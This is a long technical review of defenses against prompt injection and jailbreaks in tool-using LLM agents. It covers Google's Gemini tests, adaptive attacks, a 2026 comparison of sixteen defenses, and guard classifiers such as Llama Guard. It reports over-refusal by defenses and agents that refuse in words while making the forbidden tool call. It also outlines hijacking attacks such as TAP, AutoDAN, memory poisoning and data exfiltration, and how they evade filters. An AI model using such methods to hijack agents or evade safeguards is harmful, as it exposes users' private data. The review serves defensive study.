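Paraphrasing is more useful on reports, emails and web pages, when the agent needs their content but not their exact wording. Google's researchers tried it on retrieved emails in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Pai (2026) tried it on professional documents in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*. Pai's 45 tasks used synthetic documents and were split evenly among finance, law and general subjects. An attacking model added passages in the document's style, such as a fake analyst comment recommending a sale. Claude Haiku 4.5 then paraphrased each document before the agent read it.

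| Agent's model | Attack success without paraphrasing | With paraphrasing | Tasks completed without paraphrasing | With paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 4.4% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 10.0% | 75.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.1% | 3.3% | 72.2% | 78.3% |

The agents completed more tasks with the defense. Llama gained most because most of its failures without the defense were refusals, and it no longer refused when the documents were paraphrased. Pai argues that paraphrasing removes the authoritative tone and keeps the facts. The passages were fluent, so the defense did not work by breaking an exact string. It was less effective in finance, where genuine documents also give firm recommendations, and 13.3% of the attacks on Llama still succeeded there. Each paraphrase took one or two seconds and cost at most 0.3 cents. The tasks included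 no code.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared edits to tool results with edits to tool calls. One model, the Sanitizer, removed suspicious instructions from each tool result before the agent read it. Another, the Minimizer, removed unnecessary information from the arguments of each call before the tool ran. They tested a GPT-4o agent on the AgentDojo benchmark, which includes banking, travel and office tasks. Without a defense, the agent completed 83.0% of harmless tasks, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded.

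The Sanitizer lowered attack success to 0% and task completion to 74.1%. The Minimizer lowered attack success only to 18.2%, and task completion fell to 70.0%, partly because it sometimes deleted information that the task required. The error margins on task completion are 5 to 8 points, so the difference between the two defenses may be chance. Using both together reduced completion to 58.4%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues take the Sanitizer's 0% attack success as a sign that the benchmark's attacks are too weak.

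Stronger attacks can get past paraphrasing. *ToolTweak* (2025) examines tool descriptions that a supplier has written to make agents choose its tool over equivalent ones. Paraphrasing the descriptions in neutral language brought the selection rate of crudely manipulated tools close to the 20% expected by chance, but tools with optimized descriptions kept much of their advantage. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) built attacks against eight defenses, including paraphrasing of tool results, and succeeded more than 50% of the time against each one.

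Paraphrasing the user's instructions offers less protection. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested it against planted documents that rank highly in an agent's search results. Rewording the query typically lowered the attack's success by less than 10%, and attackers who prepared for several wordings recovered the loss. Losing a detail also does the most damage in the user's instructions, for instance if the paraphrase drops a request to leave one folder untouched.

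A harness that paraphrases retrieved prose should therefore pass code, JSON, file names and identifiers through unchanged, or replace them with placeholders and restore them afterwards. An attacker can hide instructions in a code comment or a JSON field, so the exempt parts need a different check. This arrangement protects an honest user from planted text and disrupts a suffix that a dishonest user has hidden in a document. It does not protect against a harmful request in the user's own message, because that message reaches the model unchanged.

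## Google's 2025 test of chat defenses on a tool-using Gemini

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, which tests chat-era defenses on a model that reads a user's email and calendar and can act on what it reads. Shi and colleagues tried perplexity filtering, paraphrasing and a safety classifier. They also tried two defenses designed for retrieved text: spotlighting, which marks the text as outside material, and a written warning about it. They tested three generations of Gemini and found that a useful defense could seem to stop working from one generation to the next.

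### The hijacking scenario

A user's conversation with an assistant contains private information. An attacker who cannot see the conversation sends the user an email or calendar entry containing planted instructions. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant retrieves the planted text. The attack succeeds only if the assistant then makes a particular function call that sends the private information to the attacker.

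Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the email version. The model has functions for summarizing the latest emails and for sending one. Gemini wrote the test conversations, and the secret in them is an invented passport number. An attack succeeds if the function call contains both the number and the attacker's address, so no judge has to decide whether a reply is harmful. Zhan and colleagues likewise say of their own agent test that executing a tool is a clearer criterion than the keyword lists and model verdicts used in the jailbreak literature.

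The attacker's text also has to work on new conversations. A search program improves the text on one set of conversations, and the researchers then measure its success rate on a held-out set (500 scenarios in the technical report). Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes this as harder than getting a model to produce a generic bad reply, because the same text must extract whatever secret each conversation contains. With 500 scenarios, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

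Three automated attacks recur in Google's results:

- Actor Critic has a second model write persuasive planted text and revise it according to how likely the target model is to make the harmful call.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to a blunt request and keeps those that make the call more likely.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) has a model invent scenarios, such as role-play, and sees only the target's written replies.

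Unlike TAP, Actor Critic and Beam Search need probability scores that an outsider normally can't get from someone else's assistant, so the test somewhat favors the attacker.

### Gemini 1.5: good scores against the wrong attacks

Shi and colleagues ran the early tests with emails. They set the perplexity filter's threshold to flag 1% of harmless inputs. The filter caught 75% of the random-token attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller and faster model, and 68.75% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the fluent attacks.

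Paraphrasing the retrieved text did much better. On Flash, it cut one attack's success rate from 97.6% to 1% and another's from 84.4% to 0%, but it cut a third's only from 82.4% to 40%.

The third attack was almost certainly TAP. The technical report implies undefended success rates on the same model of 96.2% for Actor Critic, 84.4% for Beam Search and 82.2% for TAP, which nearly match the three starting figures. If so, paraphrasing stopped Actor Critic's readable prose as well as the random tokens. A plausible reason is that Actor Critic tunes its wording to the model's probabilities, so even natural-looking text can depend on exact phrasing. TAP doesn't use the probabilities and has to find a situation that makes the model comply, and paraphrasing keeps that situation intact.

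The safety classifier was unusable for this purpose because it flagged 82.1% of benign emails in the Flash tests and 31.1% in the Pro tests. Even at the lower rate, only about 2% of inboxes of ten benign emails would pass without a flag, assuming false alarms are independent.

The likely cause is that the classifier detects unsafe content, which has little to do with whether a text is an injection. Ordinary email is full of medical appointments, debts, passwords and angry complaints, and much of it tells the reader to do something. An injection need not mention anything dangerous. "Send my passport number to this address" is a legitimate instruction when it comes from the user and an attack when a stranger has written it into an email. A classifier that sees only the text cannot tell these apart, so raising its threshold would reduce false alarms without making it better at finding injections.

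Google's products use a more specialized classifier. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes models trained on a catalog of real vulnerabilities and adversarial examples to detect malicious instructions in emails and files. The system can remove retrieved items that contain such instructions and answer from the rest. The 82.1% came from a poorly matched classifier, so it doesn't justify dismissing all classifiers.

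### Gemini 2.0: what changed when the attacker could choose

To test Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues planted instructions in calendar entries. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time against the perplexity filter.

This figure and the earlier 75% measure different things, so the same filter could produce both on the same model. The filter caught 75% of one kind of attack. The later figure describes an attacker who may use any of the methods and has no reason to keep using random tokens against a filter that detects them.

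The attack success rates without defenses in *Gemini 2.5* show how much the choice of attack matters. The report lists the rates for the newer models and the change from Gemini 1.5, so readers can calculate the older rates.

| Model | Actor Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.2% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.2% | 99.4% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0% | 67.2% | 98.4% |
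| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 4.2% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.4% | 63.8% | 30.8% |

A perplexity filter that stopped every gibberish attack from Beam Search and nothing else would have lowered the best attack's success rate by at most 2.4 points on these models. The rate would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.4% on 2.5 Pro and from 99.4% to 98.2% on 1.5 Pro. It would not have changed on the three Flash models, where a fluent attack was already the most successful.

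TAP was the weakest attack on both 1.5 models but the strongest on 2.0 Flash. It succeeded more often on 2.0 Flash than on 1.5 Flash, while the other two attacks became less effective. Google attributes this to more capable models being better at following the elaborate scenarios that TAP invents. The smaller 2.0 Flash-Lite resisted TAP better, at 64.8%, which the report attributes to its lower capability rather than greater resilience.

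Capability alone does not explain how well a model resisted the attacks. The report describes 2.5 Pro as less resilient than the smaller 2.5 Flash. Actor Critic and Beam Search did succeed more often on Pro, but TAP succeeded less often. Differences in training probably matter too, and they are hard for an outsider to predict.

These reversals are a practical problem for developers who want to adopt a published defense. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, paraphrasing did poorly against only one of the three attacks, which was then the least successful of them. The attacks' average success rate with paraphrasing was about 14%, which sounds tolerable. On 2.0 Flash, the attack that best survived paraphrasing was also the most successful against the undefended model. The average from 1.5 Flash would therefore have been a poor basis for deciding how to protect 2.0 Flash, even if paraphrasing worked exactly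 as before.

The test material also changed from email to calendar entries, so the published figures cannot isolate the effect of the model version. They do show that a defense's score depends on the combination of model, attack and harmless material, so the defense needs to be tested again when a developer upgrades the model.

### Old attacks and attacks built for the defense

Shi and colleagues also compared static attacks on Gemini 2.0 with adaptive ones, which they found by searching with the defense in place. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of 24 cases.

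In the other eight, the static attack did better, even though an adaptive attacker can always reuse old material. The search must sometimes have failed to find a text as good as one that already existed. An automated adaptive attack therefore also gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. A careful evaluation would take the higher of the two rates for each defense.

The contrast is much larger for Gemini 2.5. Old attacks succeeded in 18% of cases, while an adaptive attack succeeded in 94.6%. The two rates come from different test sets, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of adaptation. Google's technical report, which used its own scenarios, gives a highest attack success rate of 63.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53.6% on Flash. Still, a team that had tested only with old attacks would have recorded the 18% and had little reason to test further.

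Zhan and colleagues had found the same pattern two months earlier on much smaller models. They tested two agents, one built on Vicuna-7B and prompted to use tools, the other built on a version of Llama 3 8B trained to call functions. Half of their 100 test cases involved direct harm, such as unauthorized payments, and half involved data theft. Without a defense, plainly worded planted instructions succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 50% of cases on the Llama agent too, so its 9% rate mostly reflected the weakness of the original attacks.

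For the perplexity filter and paraphrasing, Zhan and colleagues also compared adversarial strings optimized without regard to the defense with strings optimized against it:

| Defense | Agent | String not adapted to the defense | Adapted string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama | 8% | 54% |

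Their perplexity filter caught about 65% of the unadapted strings, close to the 68.75–75% in Google's early tests, but only 1% of the adapted ones. It caught none of the plainly worded injections because the researchers had deliberately set the threshold high enough to let all of those through. A ProtectAI detector trained to recognize injections caught 61% of the plainly worded ones. Against attacks adapted to evade it, the detector caught 1% on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

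These attackers had full access to the agent's model, the defense model and the prompts, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant does not have. The adversarial strings also targeted only the agent's first action after reading the planted text. In the data-theft cases, which required a second action to send the stolen data out, the attacks made that second step only slightly more likely to succeed. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how the defenses affected harmless tasks or test defenses in combination. Their results show that a well-informed attacker can break each defense, but not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

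### Training the model and placing the warning

Google added adversarial training to Gemini 2.5, generating prompt injections and training the model to carry on with the user's task when it encounters them. According to the technical report, this training is why attacks succeed less often against Gemini 2.5 than against 1.5, even though the newer models are more capable. The largest drop was for Flash against the Beam Search attack, from 84.4% to 4.2%.

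With training alone, every attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro still succeeded at least 30% of the time. Shi and colleagues obtained a much lower rate, 6.2%, when they combined training with a warning placed after the retrieved text. This is the best result discussed here for a defended Gemini 2.5, and the warning adds only a few sentences to the prompt. Even at that rate, an attacker who sent the same text to 1,000 people whose assistants then read it would cause about 62 leaks.

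The warning's position matters because a language model reads its input in order. A warning at the beginning may be thousands of tokens back by the time the model decides what to do, and the planted text that follows can give the model a reason to disregard it. When the warning comes last, the model has just read that it should ignore commands in the retrieved material. The attacker then has to counter the warning in advance, which an adaptive attacker can do.

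Zhan and colleagues found something similar on the Vicuna agent. A general instruction to ignore outside commands protected it only weakly. Repeating the user's request after the tool result was the most effective prompt change, though part of its apparent advantage came from the agent producing unusable output more often, which counted as a failed attack. It still ranked first when the researchers counted only valid outputs, but it did not withstand an attack designed to defeat it.

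Spotlighting depends even more on how the model behaves, because the marks don't prevent it from following instructions in the text they enclose. On the Vicuna agent, plain delimiters were among the weaker defenses even against attacks that weren't adapted to them. Spotlighting may work better on a model that learned in training what such marks mean, which is another reason not to assume that a result for one model holds for another.

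Google's products appear to follow the same reasoning. In June 2025, Google described placing security instructions around retrieved content, in addition to hardening the model. The system also asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting calendar events. This step does not depend on recognizing an attack, so wording the injection more naturally does not help an attacker bypass it, but a careless user may still approve the action.

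### Later results

Google has since made this kind of testing routine. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says the company collects new attacks from its own testers, automated search, outside researchers and public reports. It generates variants of them, keeping some out of the training data for validation, then retrains its classifiers and revises the instructions in its prompts. It then attacks products such as Gmail and Docs with each defense switched on and off to measure the defense's effect in the product itself. However, variants of known attacks are a weaker test than an attack built against the finished defense. Gavish reports that injections now succeed less often but gives no rate.

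An outside test suggests that the problem persisted after Gemini 2.5. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) used an attacking model to develop injections against GPT-5.1, then tried them on other models. The injections succeeded in 60.0% of cases on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 40.4% on GPT-5.2 and 35.9% on GPT-5.4. Because they were developed against GPT-5.1, tailoring to Gemini can't explain its higher rate. Many of the successful injections imitated sources that an agent has reason to trust, such as compliance policies and internal memos. The scenarios differ from Google's, so these rates can't be compared directly with those for Gemini 2.5.

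### Hijacking is not misuse

All the Gemini injection tests involve an honest user and a third-party attacker. The classifier's false alarms are still relevant to misuse, because they would be just as disruptive in an agent that screens emails for signs of misuse. The 6.2% figure does not apply to misuse, where the user is the attacker, because both the warning and the training teach the model to follow the user.

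*Gemini 2.5* also reports a test closer to misuse, in which other Gemini models wrote natural-language queries to draw out dangerous content. The results did not track those for hijacking. From 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, the rate of dangerous-content violations fell from 38.3% to 25.2%, while TAP's success rate at hijacking rose from 82.2% to 98.4%. From 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash, TAP's success rate dropped to 53.6%, but the violation rate rose slightly, to 26.9%. Google was also training the 2.5 models to refuse fewer harmless requests, which may have offset some improvement in safety.

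The DTap experiments had a similar result. They included harmful requests made directly by the user, and Gemini 3 Pro was the only model tested that complied with explicitly malicious ones without a jailbreak. Google assesses this risk separately from injection. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a misuse assessment with parts on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

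## A 2026 re-test of sixteen defenses inside an agent

Google's experiments tested chat-era defenses against attackers who plant text in a user's inbox. In September 2026 Mia and colleagues published a test in which the harmful request comes from the user. They built one agent with tools, memory and retrieval, and ran it without a defense and then with each of sixteen defenses. Most of the defenses, including paraphrasing, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, date from 2023 and 2024.

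### The agent and the benchmarks

Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, chooses the agent's tools. Either the same model or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 chat model with 8 billion parameters, then writes the final answer. Choosing tools took between 8.5 and 9.2 seconds under every defense, while writing the final answer took from 2 seconds to almost 14 minutes. The defenses therefore seem to have acted only on the final answer.

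The requests came from three benchmarks:

- *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon, and 200 harmful prompts.
- AdvBench is the list of plainly worded harmful requests that Jain and colleagues used to set their perplexity threshold. Mia and colleagues took its first 50 requests and applied nine jailbreak attacks to each.
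- AgentHarm, which Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, introduced, contains 110 malicious tasks that take several tool calls, such as finding a seller of forged passports and emailing an order.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged whether answers gave meaningful help with harmful requests and whether the agent refused harmless ones, counting partial refusals as refusals. It also graded answers to harmless prompts for relevance, quality and helpfulness, and the utility score is the average of these grades.

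### Plain requests left little to stop

Without a defense, about seven of the harmful XSTest prompts (3.67%) succeeded on Qwen and about five (2.51%) on Llama. Self-Reminder, which adds safety instructions to the prompt, reduced Qwen's total to about two. With so few prompts, the improvement could be due to chance, and even a perfect defense would have stopped only about seven on Qwen.

Several defenses made harmful prompts succeed more often. Paraphrasing raised the success rate from 3.67% to 10.44% on Qwen, or about 19 prompts, and from 2.51% to 6.50% on Llama. SmoothLLM raised it to 11.46% and 8.00%. These prompts contain no adversarial suffix to break, so rewriting them probably removed wording that the models had learned to refuse. Retokenization had a similar side effect on Vicuna in Jain and colleagues' tests. Aligner, a separate model that revises unsafe answers, caused the largest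 increase on Llama, to 23.81%, perhaps because it sometimes turned a refusal into a helpful answer.

The models were much weaker against jailbreaks. On undefended Llama, the nine attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average. AutoDAN, an automated search for readable jailbreak prompts, reached 76%, and CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code, reached 62%.

This difference undermines the study's overall ranking, which combines security, utility and efficiency into one score. The ranking uses only the XSTest results, so a defense gets no credit for stopping a jailbreak. The undefended agent comes third on Qwen and second on Llama, behind Self-Eval, in which the model checks its own answer. An operator who followed the ranking would add Self-Eval to Llama, and AutoDAN would still succeed 44% of the time.

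### What protection cost

The table shows the results for Llama under some of the defenses. The attack columns come from AdvBench and the other three from XSTest.

| Defense | Average attack success | Most successful attack | Over-refusal | Utility | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 76% | 8.0% | 76.0% | 14 s |
| Paraphrasing | 0.67% | 2% | 33.2% | 47.0% | 41 s |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 60% | 10.0% | 66.6% | 59 s |
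| Erase-and-check | 21.1% | 46% | 46.8% | 56.3% | 19 s |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 20% | 22.0% | 75.3% | 15 s |
| Self-Eval | 17.8% | 44% | 5.2% | 77.5% | 14 s |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 18% | 6.4% | 74.6% | 16 s |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 14 s |

Paraphrasing gave the best protection of any defense that still let the agent answer harmless questions. Only three of 450 attacks succeeded, compared with 153 without a defense. However, the agent then refused a third of the harmless prompts, and the quality grade of its answers fell from 68% to 36%. Their relevance grade fell less, from 95% to 73%, so many answers were on the right topic but poor.

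XSTest's harmless prompts are deliberately written to look harmful, so an operator should not expect to lose a third of ordinary traffic. Still, the paraphraser raised the false-positive rate on these prompts from 8.0% to 33.2%, which is a real drawback. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a separate benchmark of jailbreak defenses, also found high over-refusal on XSTest, especially among rule-based defenses and cautious self-checks. Self-Eval did not have this problem on Llama, so a defense's general type does not reliably predict its false-positive rate.

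SmoothLLM was slow as well as weak. On Qwen, it increased the average response time from 72 to 825 seconds. Qwen reasons before it answers, so each extra copy of the prompt adds a lot of time. The recorded number of tokens rose by only 29%, though, so the count apparently omits most of the copies that SmoothLLM discards. The study's token figures therefore understate the cost to an operator who pays per token.

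SafeProbing, one of the newest methods in the test (2026), offered the best compromise on Llama. It cut average attack success to 5.1%, slightly reduced over-refusal and added about two seconds to the response time. On Qwen, however, it nearly doubled the response time, to 141 seconds. SafeProbing probes the model for signs of harmful content as it writes, and substitutes a fixed refusal when it finds them. This requires access to the model's internals, which a business that uses a model through an API does not have.

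The sample is too small for fine comparisons between these defenses. With 50 requests per attack, a measured success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. The nine attacks are also general-purpose, and an attacker who knew about the paraphraser could probably succeed more than 0.67% of the time, as Zhan and colleagues' adaptive attacks suggest.

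GCG, the suffix attack that many of the older defenses were designed to stop, never succeeded on undefended Llama, so these results cannot show which defenses work against suffixes. Either the newer model resists the attack or this run of it was weak.

### Signs of a faulty setup

Prompt Guard, a small classifier that labels incoming prompts, made the agent refuse all 250 harmless prompts with both models. Mia and colleagues present this as an extreme case of trading usefulness for security. A configuration error seems more likely, because a classifier that flags everything isn't separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. A threshold set far too low would produce this result, as would code that treats every label as an alarm.

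The timings also look wrong. A filter that rejects a prompt before the model sees it should save the time needed to write an answer. With Prompt Guard, Qwen's final answer took 62 seconds, compared with 63 without a defense, even though the study recorded no reasoning tokens and very few other tokens. The agent may have written a full answer and discarded it. The 0% attack success in the table is therefore not evidence that Prompt Guard can recognize a jailbreak.

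Robust Aligned, which randomly drops parts of the prompt, also refused every harmless XSTest prompt, but it let through 24% of the CodeChameleon attacks and 16% of the TAP attacks. A working defense seems unlikely to refuse a question about balloons yet accept these attacks. The study's survey of defenses lists only a "minor impact on benign responses" as this method's limitation.

A smaller error is that Self-Eval and Self-Reminder have identical token counts on Qwen to two decimal places. At least one of those rows is probably a copying mistake. None of this directly affects the paraphrasing results, but it is a reason to trust the study's large differences more than its small ones.

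### Safe answers after unsafe plans

To test the agent's intermediate steps, Mia and colleagues used AgentHarm requests and three attacks. TRACE targets planning by splitting a harmful task into parts and adjusting them in response to feedback. MINJA uses ordinary queries to plant misleading entries in the agent's memory. AgenticRed automatically develops new jailbreak prompts. Llama wrote the final answers, and GPT-5-mini judged the plans, memory entries and answers.

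| Attack | Defense | Harmful final answers | Unsafe intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.5% | 26.0% of plans |
| TRACE | None | 11.5% | 91.5% of plans |
| TRACE | Self-Eval | 0% | 93.6% of plans |
| TRACE | Erase-and-check | 1.9% | 89.6% of plans |
| MINJA | None | 17.3% | 93.2% of memory entries |
| MINJA | Self-Eval | 0% | 95.7% of memory entries |
| AgenticRed | None | 25.0% | 35.1% of plans |
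| AgenticRed | Self-Eval | 0% | 26.1% of plans |

A test of final answers alone would have given Self-Eval a perfect score against TRACE, although the judge considered 93.6% of the plans unsafe. This gap is partly due to the agent's design, in which Self-Eval acts on the final answer and cannot change a plan that already exists. The result does not show whether Self-Eval would have recognized the unsafe plans if it had read them.

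Self-Eval also added much more delay under attack. It added less than a second on XSTest but raised the response time from 122 to 503 seconds with TRACE.

With no defense in place, TRACE raised the share of unsafe plans from 26.0% to 91.5% but did not produce more harmful answers. The percentages of harmful answers fit a set of 52 requests, which means that six answers were harmful with TRACE and seven without it. Most of the unsafe plans therefore did not lead to harmful answers. MINJA's planted entries reached the agent in every case, but harmful answers rose only from seven to nine.

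The requests probably came from the chat-only version of AgentHarm, which Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote so that a direct answer is enough, rather than from the original tool tasks. The study calls them "AgentHarm-chat", and in most runs the agent made about 1.3 to 1.5 tool calls per request, whereas the original tasks use 3.5 different tools on average. Models also refuse the chat version more often. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests but only 50.0% of the corresponding agent tasks. The final answers may therefore look safer here than they would in real tool work.

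The two benchmarks also differ in how they judge harm. Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly use fixed rules that check, for example, whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and sent an email to the right address. They use a language model only to judge narrow points, such as whether the email asks for a passport, and warn that having a model grade a whole output invites bias and manipulation. Mia and colleagues had GPT-5-mini decide whether an entire plan was unsafe, and they report a manual check only for the AdvBench results.

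Its verdicts on tool use are especially hard to interpret. With no attack and no defense, it labeled 75% of task-related tool interactions and 94% of search inputs unsafe. Every request in this set is harmful, so a search that just repeats the user's words could be labeled unsafe. Under AgenticRed, the rate of unsafe tool interactions fell to 61%, even though harmful answers nearly doubled. Because the rate starts so high and falls under a successful attack, it can't show much about which defense protects the tools.

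Both models are also small. In the original AgentHarm tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.7% on harmless versions of the tasks when it did not refuse, compared with 89.9% for GPT-4o. A more capable agent would presumably carry out more of its unsafe plans.

### When an unsafe step does harm

An unsafe plan does no harm if the agent never carries out any of it or shows it to anyone. The 93.6% would therefore be a serious failure in some products and nearly irrelevant in others, depending on what happens between the plan and the final check.

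The clearest case is a tool with effects outside the conversation. In the passport task, an agent searches for a seller, reads a page and sends an email. A check on the final answer can stop the agent from reporting that it has placed the order, but the seller already has the email. If the agent refuses after searching but before sending the email, the harmful part of the task never happens. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that refusals sometimes came only after several tools had run. They also point out that a late refusal can prevent more harm in an agent than in a chat, where the model may already have given away the information.

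A plan can also be harmful as text, because many coding agents display their plans and tool results while they work or save them to the user's disk. A detailed plan may give a malicious user everything the agent withholds from its final answer. Memory entries pose a different risk because they can influence a later session in which no one repeats the original attack.

Read-only lookups fall between these cases. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a tool that fetches a web page. Llama-3.1-8B used it on 70.3% of harmful requests. Fetching a page changes nothing in the world, so the researchers counted harm only in the answer. Llama's answer was harmful after 60.1% of these calls and never when it made no call. The pages were chosen because they supported the harmful task, and the model may not have called the tool on requests it would have refused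 anyway. Still, a lookup can supply the material for a harmful answer, so it is a reasonable place for a closer check.

Other studies have used fixed rules to measure unsafe calls to tools that do act on the world. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used matched requests for finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. Its rules flag a call that, for example, requests protected data or lacks a required approval. Of the harmful requests that five open models refused in chat, 10–52% led to an unsafe call once tools were available. The rules flagged only 1.4–3.4% of harmless runs, which makes these rates easier to trust than the 75% from GPT-5-mini. However, the tool versions of the requests named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

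Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, recorded cases in which a model refused a request in writing but made the prohibited tool call in the same interaction. Nawal and colleagues found that written refusals accompanied 33.6% of the calls their models made on harmful requests. A filter that checks only the text would classify these cases as successful refusals.

*AgentDoG* (2026) therefore judges the whole trajectory, because the last message can look harmless after an unsafe action. That helps an operator find misuse and close an account, but it comes too late to stop a payment. *StepGuard* (2026) distinguishes this review of a finished record from a check on a proposed action before it runs. It also counts a trajectory as safe if the agent correctly handled a risk in it, such as a planted instruction. Under that definition, many of MINJA's planted memory entries would be risks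 that led to no harm. Of the two, only the check before execution could have stopped the email in the passport task, and none of the sixteen defenses appears to have operated at that point in Mia and colleagues' agent.

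## Safety classifiers that judge one prompt: Llama Guard and its successors

A guard model is a separate language model that labels text going into or out of the main model as safe or unsafe. Unlike a perplexity filter, it responds to the meaning of the text, and it doesn't change the text as a paraphraser does. In principle it could also check an agent's tool calls before they run. None of the sixteen defenses in Mia and colleagues' agent seems to have operated at that point. How well a guard model checks tool calls depends largely on what kinds of text its developers trained it to classify.

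### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how they trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to classify conversations. Its input has four parts:

1. The task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the model's replies.
2. A policy, which lists numbered harm categories and describes what is acceptable in each.
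3. The conversation, which may contain one exchange or several.
4. The format of the answer.

The original policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The guard first writes "safe" or "unsafe", each of which is a single token. If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line names the violated categories. The probability of the first token serves as the score to which the operator applies a threshold:

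s = P("unsafe" | task, policy, conversation)

Inan and colleagues argue that the moderation services of the time did not distinguish between risks from the user and risks from the model. In one of their examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should label the question safe and the reply unsafe.

Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can change it without retraining the guard. A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, could use a different drug policy from a school's. To teach the guard to follow whatever policy it receives, Inan and colleagues removed the violated categories from the policy in some training examples and changed the label to "safe".

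Llama Guard's training data covered less than its input format allows. Inan and colleagues started from conversations in which people had tried to draw harmful replies out of a model, kept only the first message of each, and generated new replies with a Llama model. The resulting 13,997 labeled exchanges contain no long conversations or tool calls, and only 89 of the prompts concern self-harm. The researchers reserved about a quarter of the data for testing. Training examples could be at most 4,096 tokens long.

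### What the successors judge

Meta's Prompt Guard, first released in 2024, is a much smaller classifier than Llama Guard. It has no list of harms and looks only for signs of a jailbreak or prompt injection. It reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the operator has to split longer text. Google's ShieldGemma, from the same year, checks a user's message or a model's reply against a harm policy. Google built it on Gemma 2 models, so it has their 8,192-token limit.

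Guards released in 2025 have more features. Llama Guard 4 judges images as well as text. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and one version checks a reply while the main model is still writing it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the operator's policy and reasons about it before giving a verdict. Many agent sessions would fit in full within its limit of about 131,000 tokens.

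What these classifiers judge has changed less. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard as models that read a prompt or a response, and *AgentDoG* adds that they mainly judge the last message of a chat, even when given the earlier ones. Meta tuned Llama Guard 3 for search and code-interpreter calls in 2024, but according to *AgentDoG*, developers trained many guards mainly on single prompts and short dialogues. A higher token limit lets such a guard read a long session but does not train it to recognize which steps are dangerous.

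A service may check every message it handles, so developers keep guards small to limit the cost of each check. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest Llama 2 partly for this reason. The basic verdict takes only one output token, which keeps the delay short. An operator who runs the published weights can also train the guard further and does not depend on a paid service with limited capacity or a fixed policy.

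### General models as guards

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), from the French AI safety organization CeSIA, describes BELLS, a benchmark that compared specialized guards with general models given only a short instruction to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. BELLS has 990 plainly worded prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, in 11 categories that include malware, fraud and weapons of mass destruction. More than 5,000 further prompts put such requests into three types of jailbreak: encodings such as base64, invented stories, and prompts written by an attacking model.

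The ranking combines two detection rates with the false-positive rate on plain harmless prompts. If the last is counted as the share of harmless prompts that pass, the score is

BELLS = 0.25 × D(plain) + 0.25 × D(jailbreak) + 0.5 × (1 − FPR)

where D is the share of harmful prompts that the guard detects. A guard that flags nothing gets 0.5, and so does a guard that flags everything.

The general models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Grok 2, outscored the specialized guards. Prompt Guard and ProtectAI's LLM Guard detected none of the plain harmful prompts in some categories, including malware. LLM Guard did well on jailbreaks written by an attacking model but detected no prompts encoded in base64. Some guards flagged any question inside a known jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. NVIDIA's NeMo was the best of the specialized products, but in this test it was a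 general model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an elaborate prompt.

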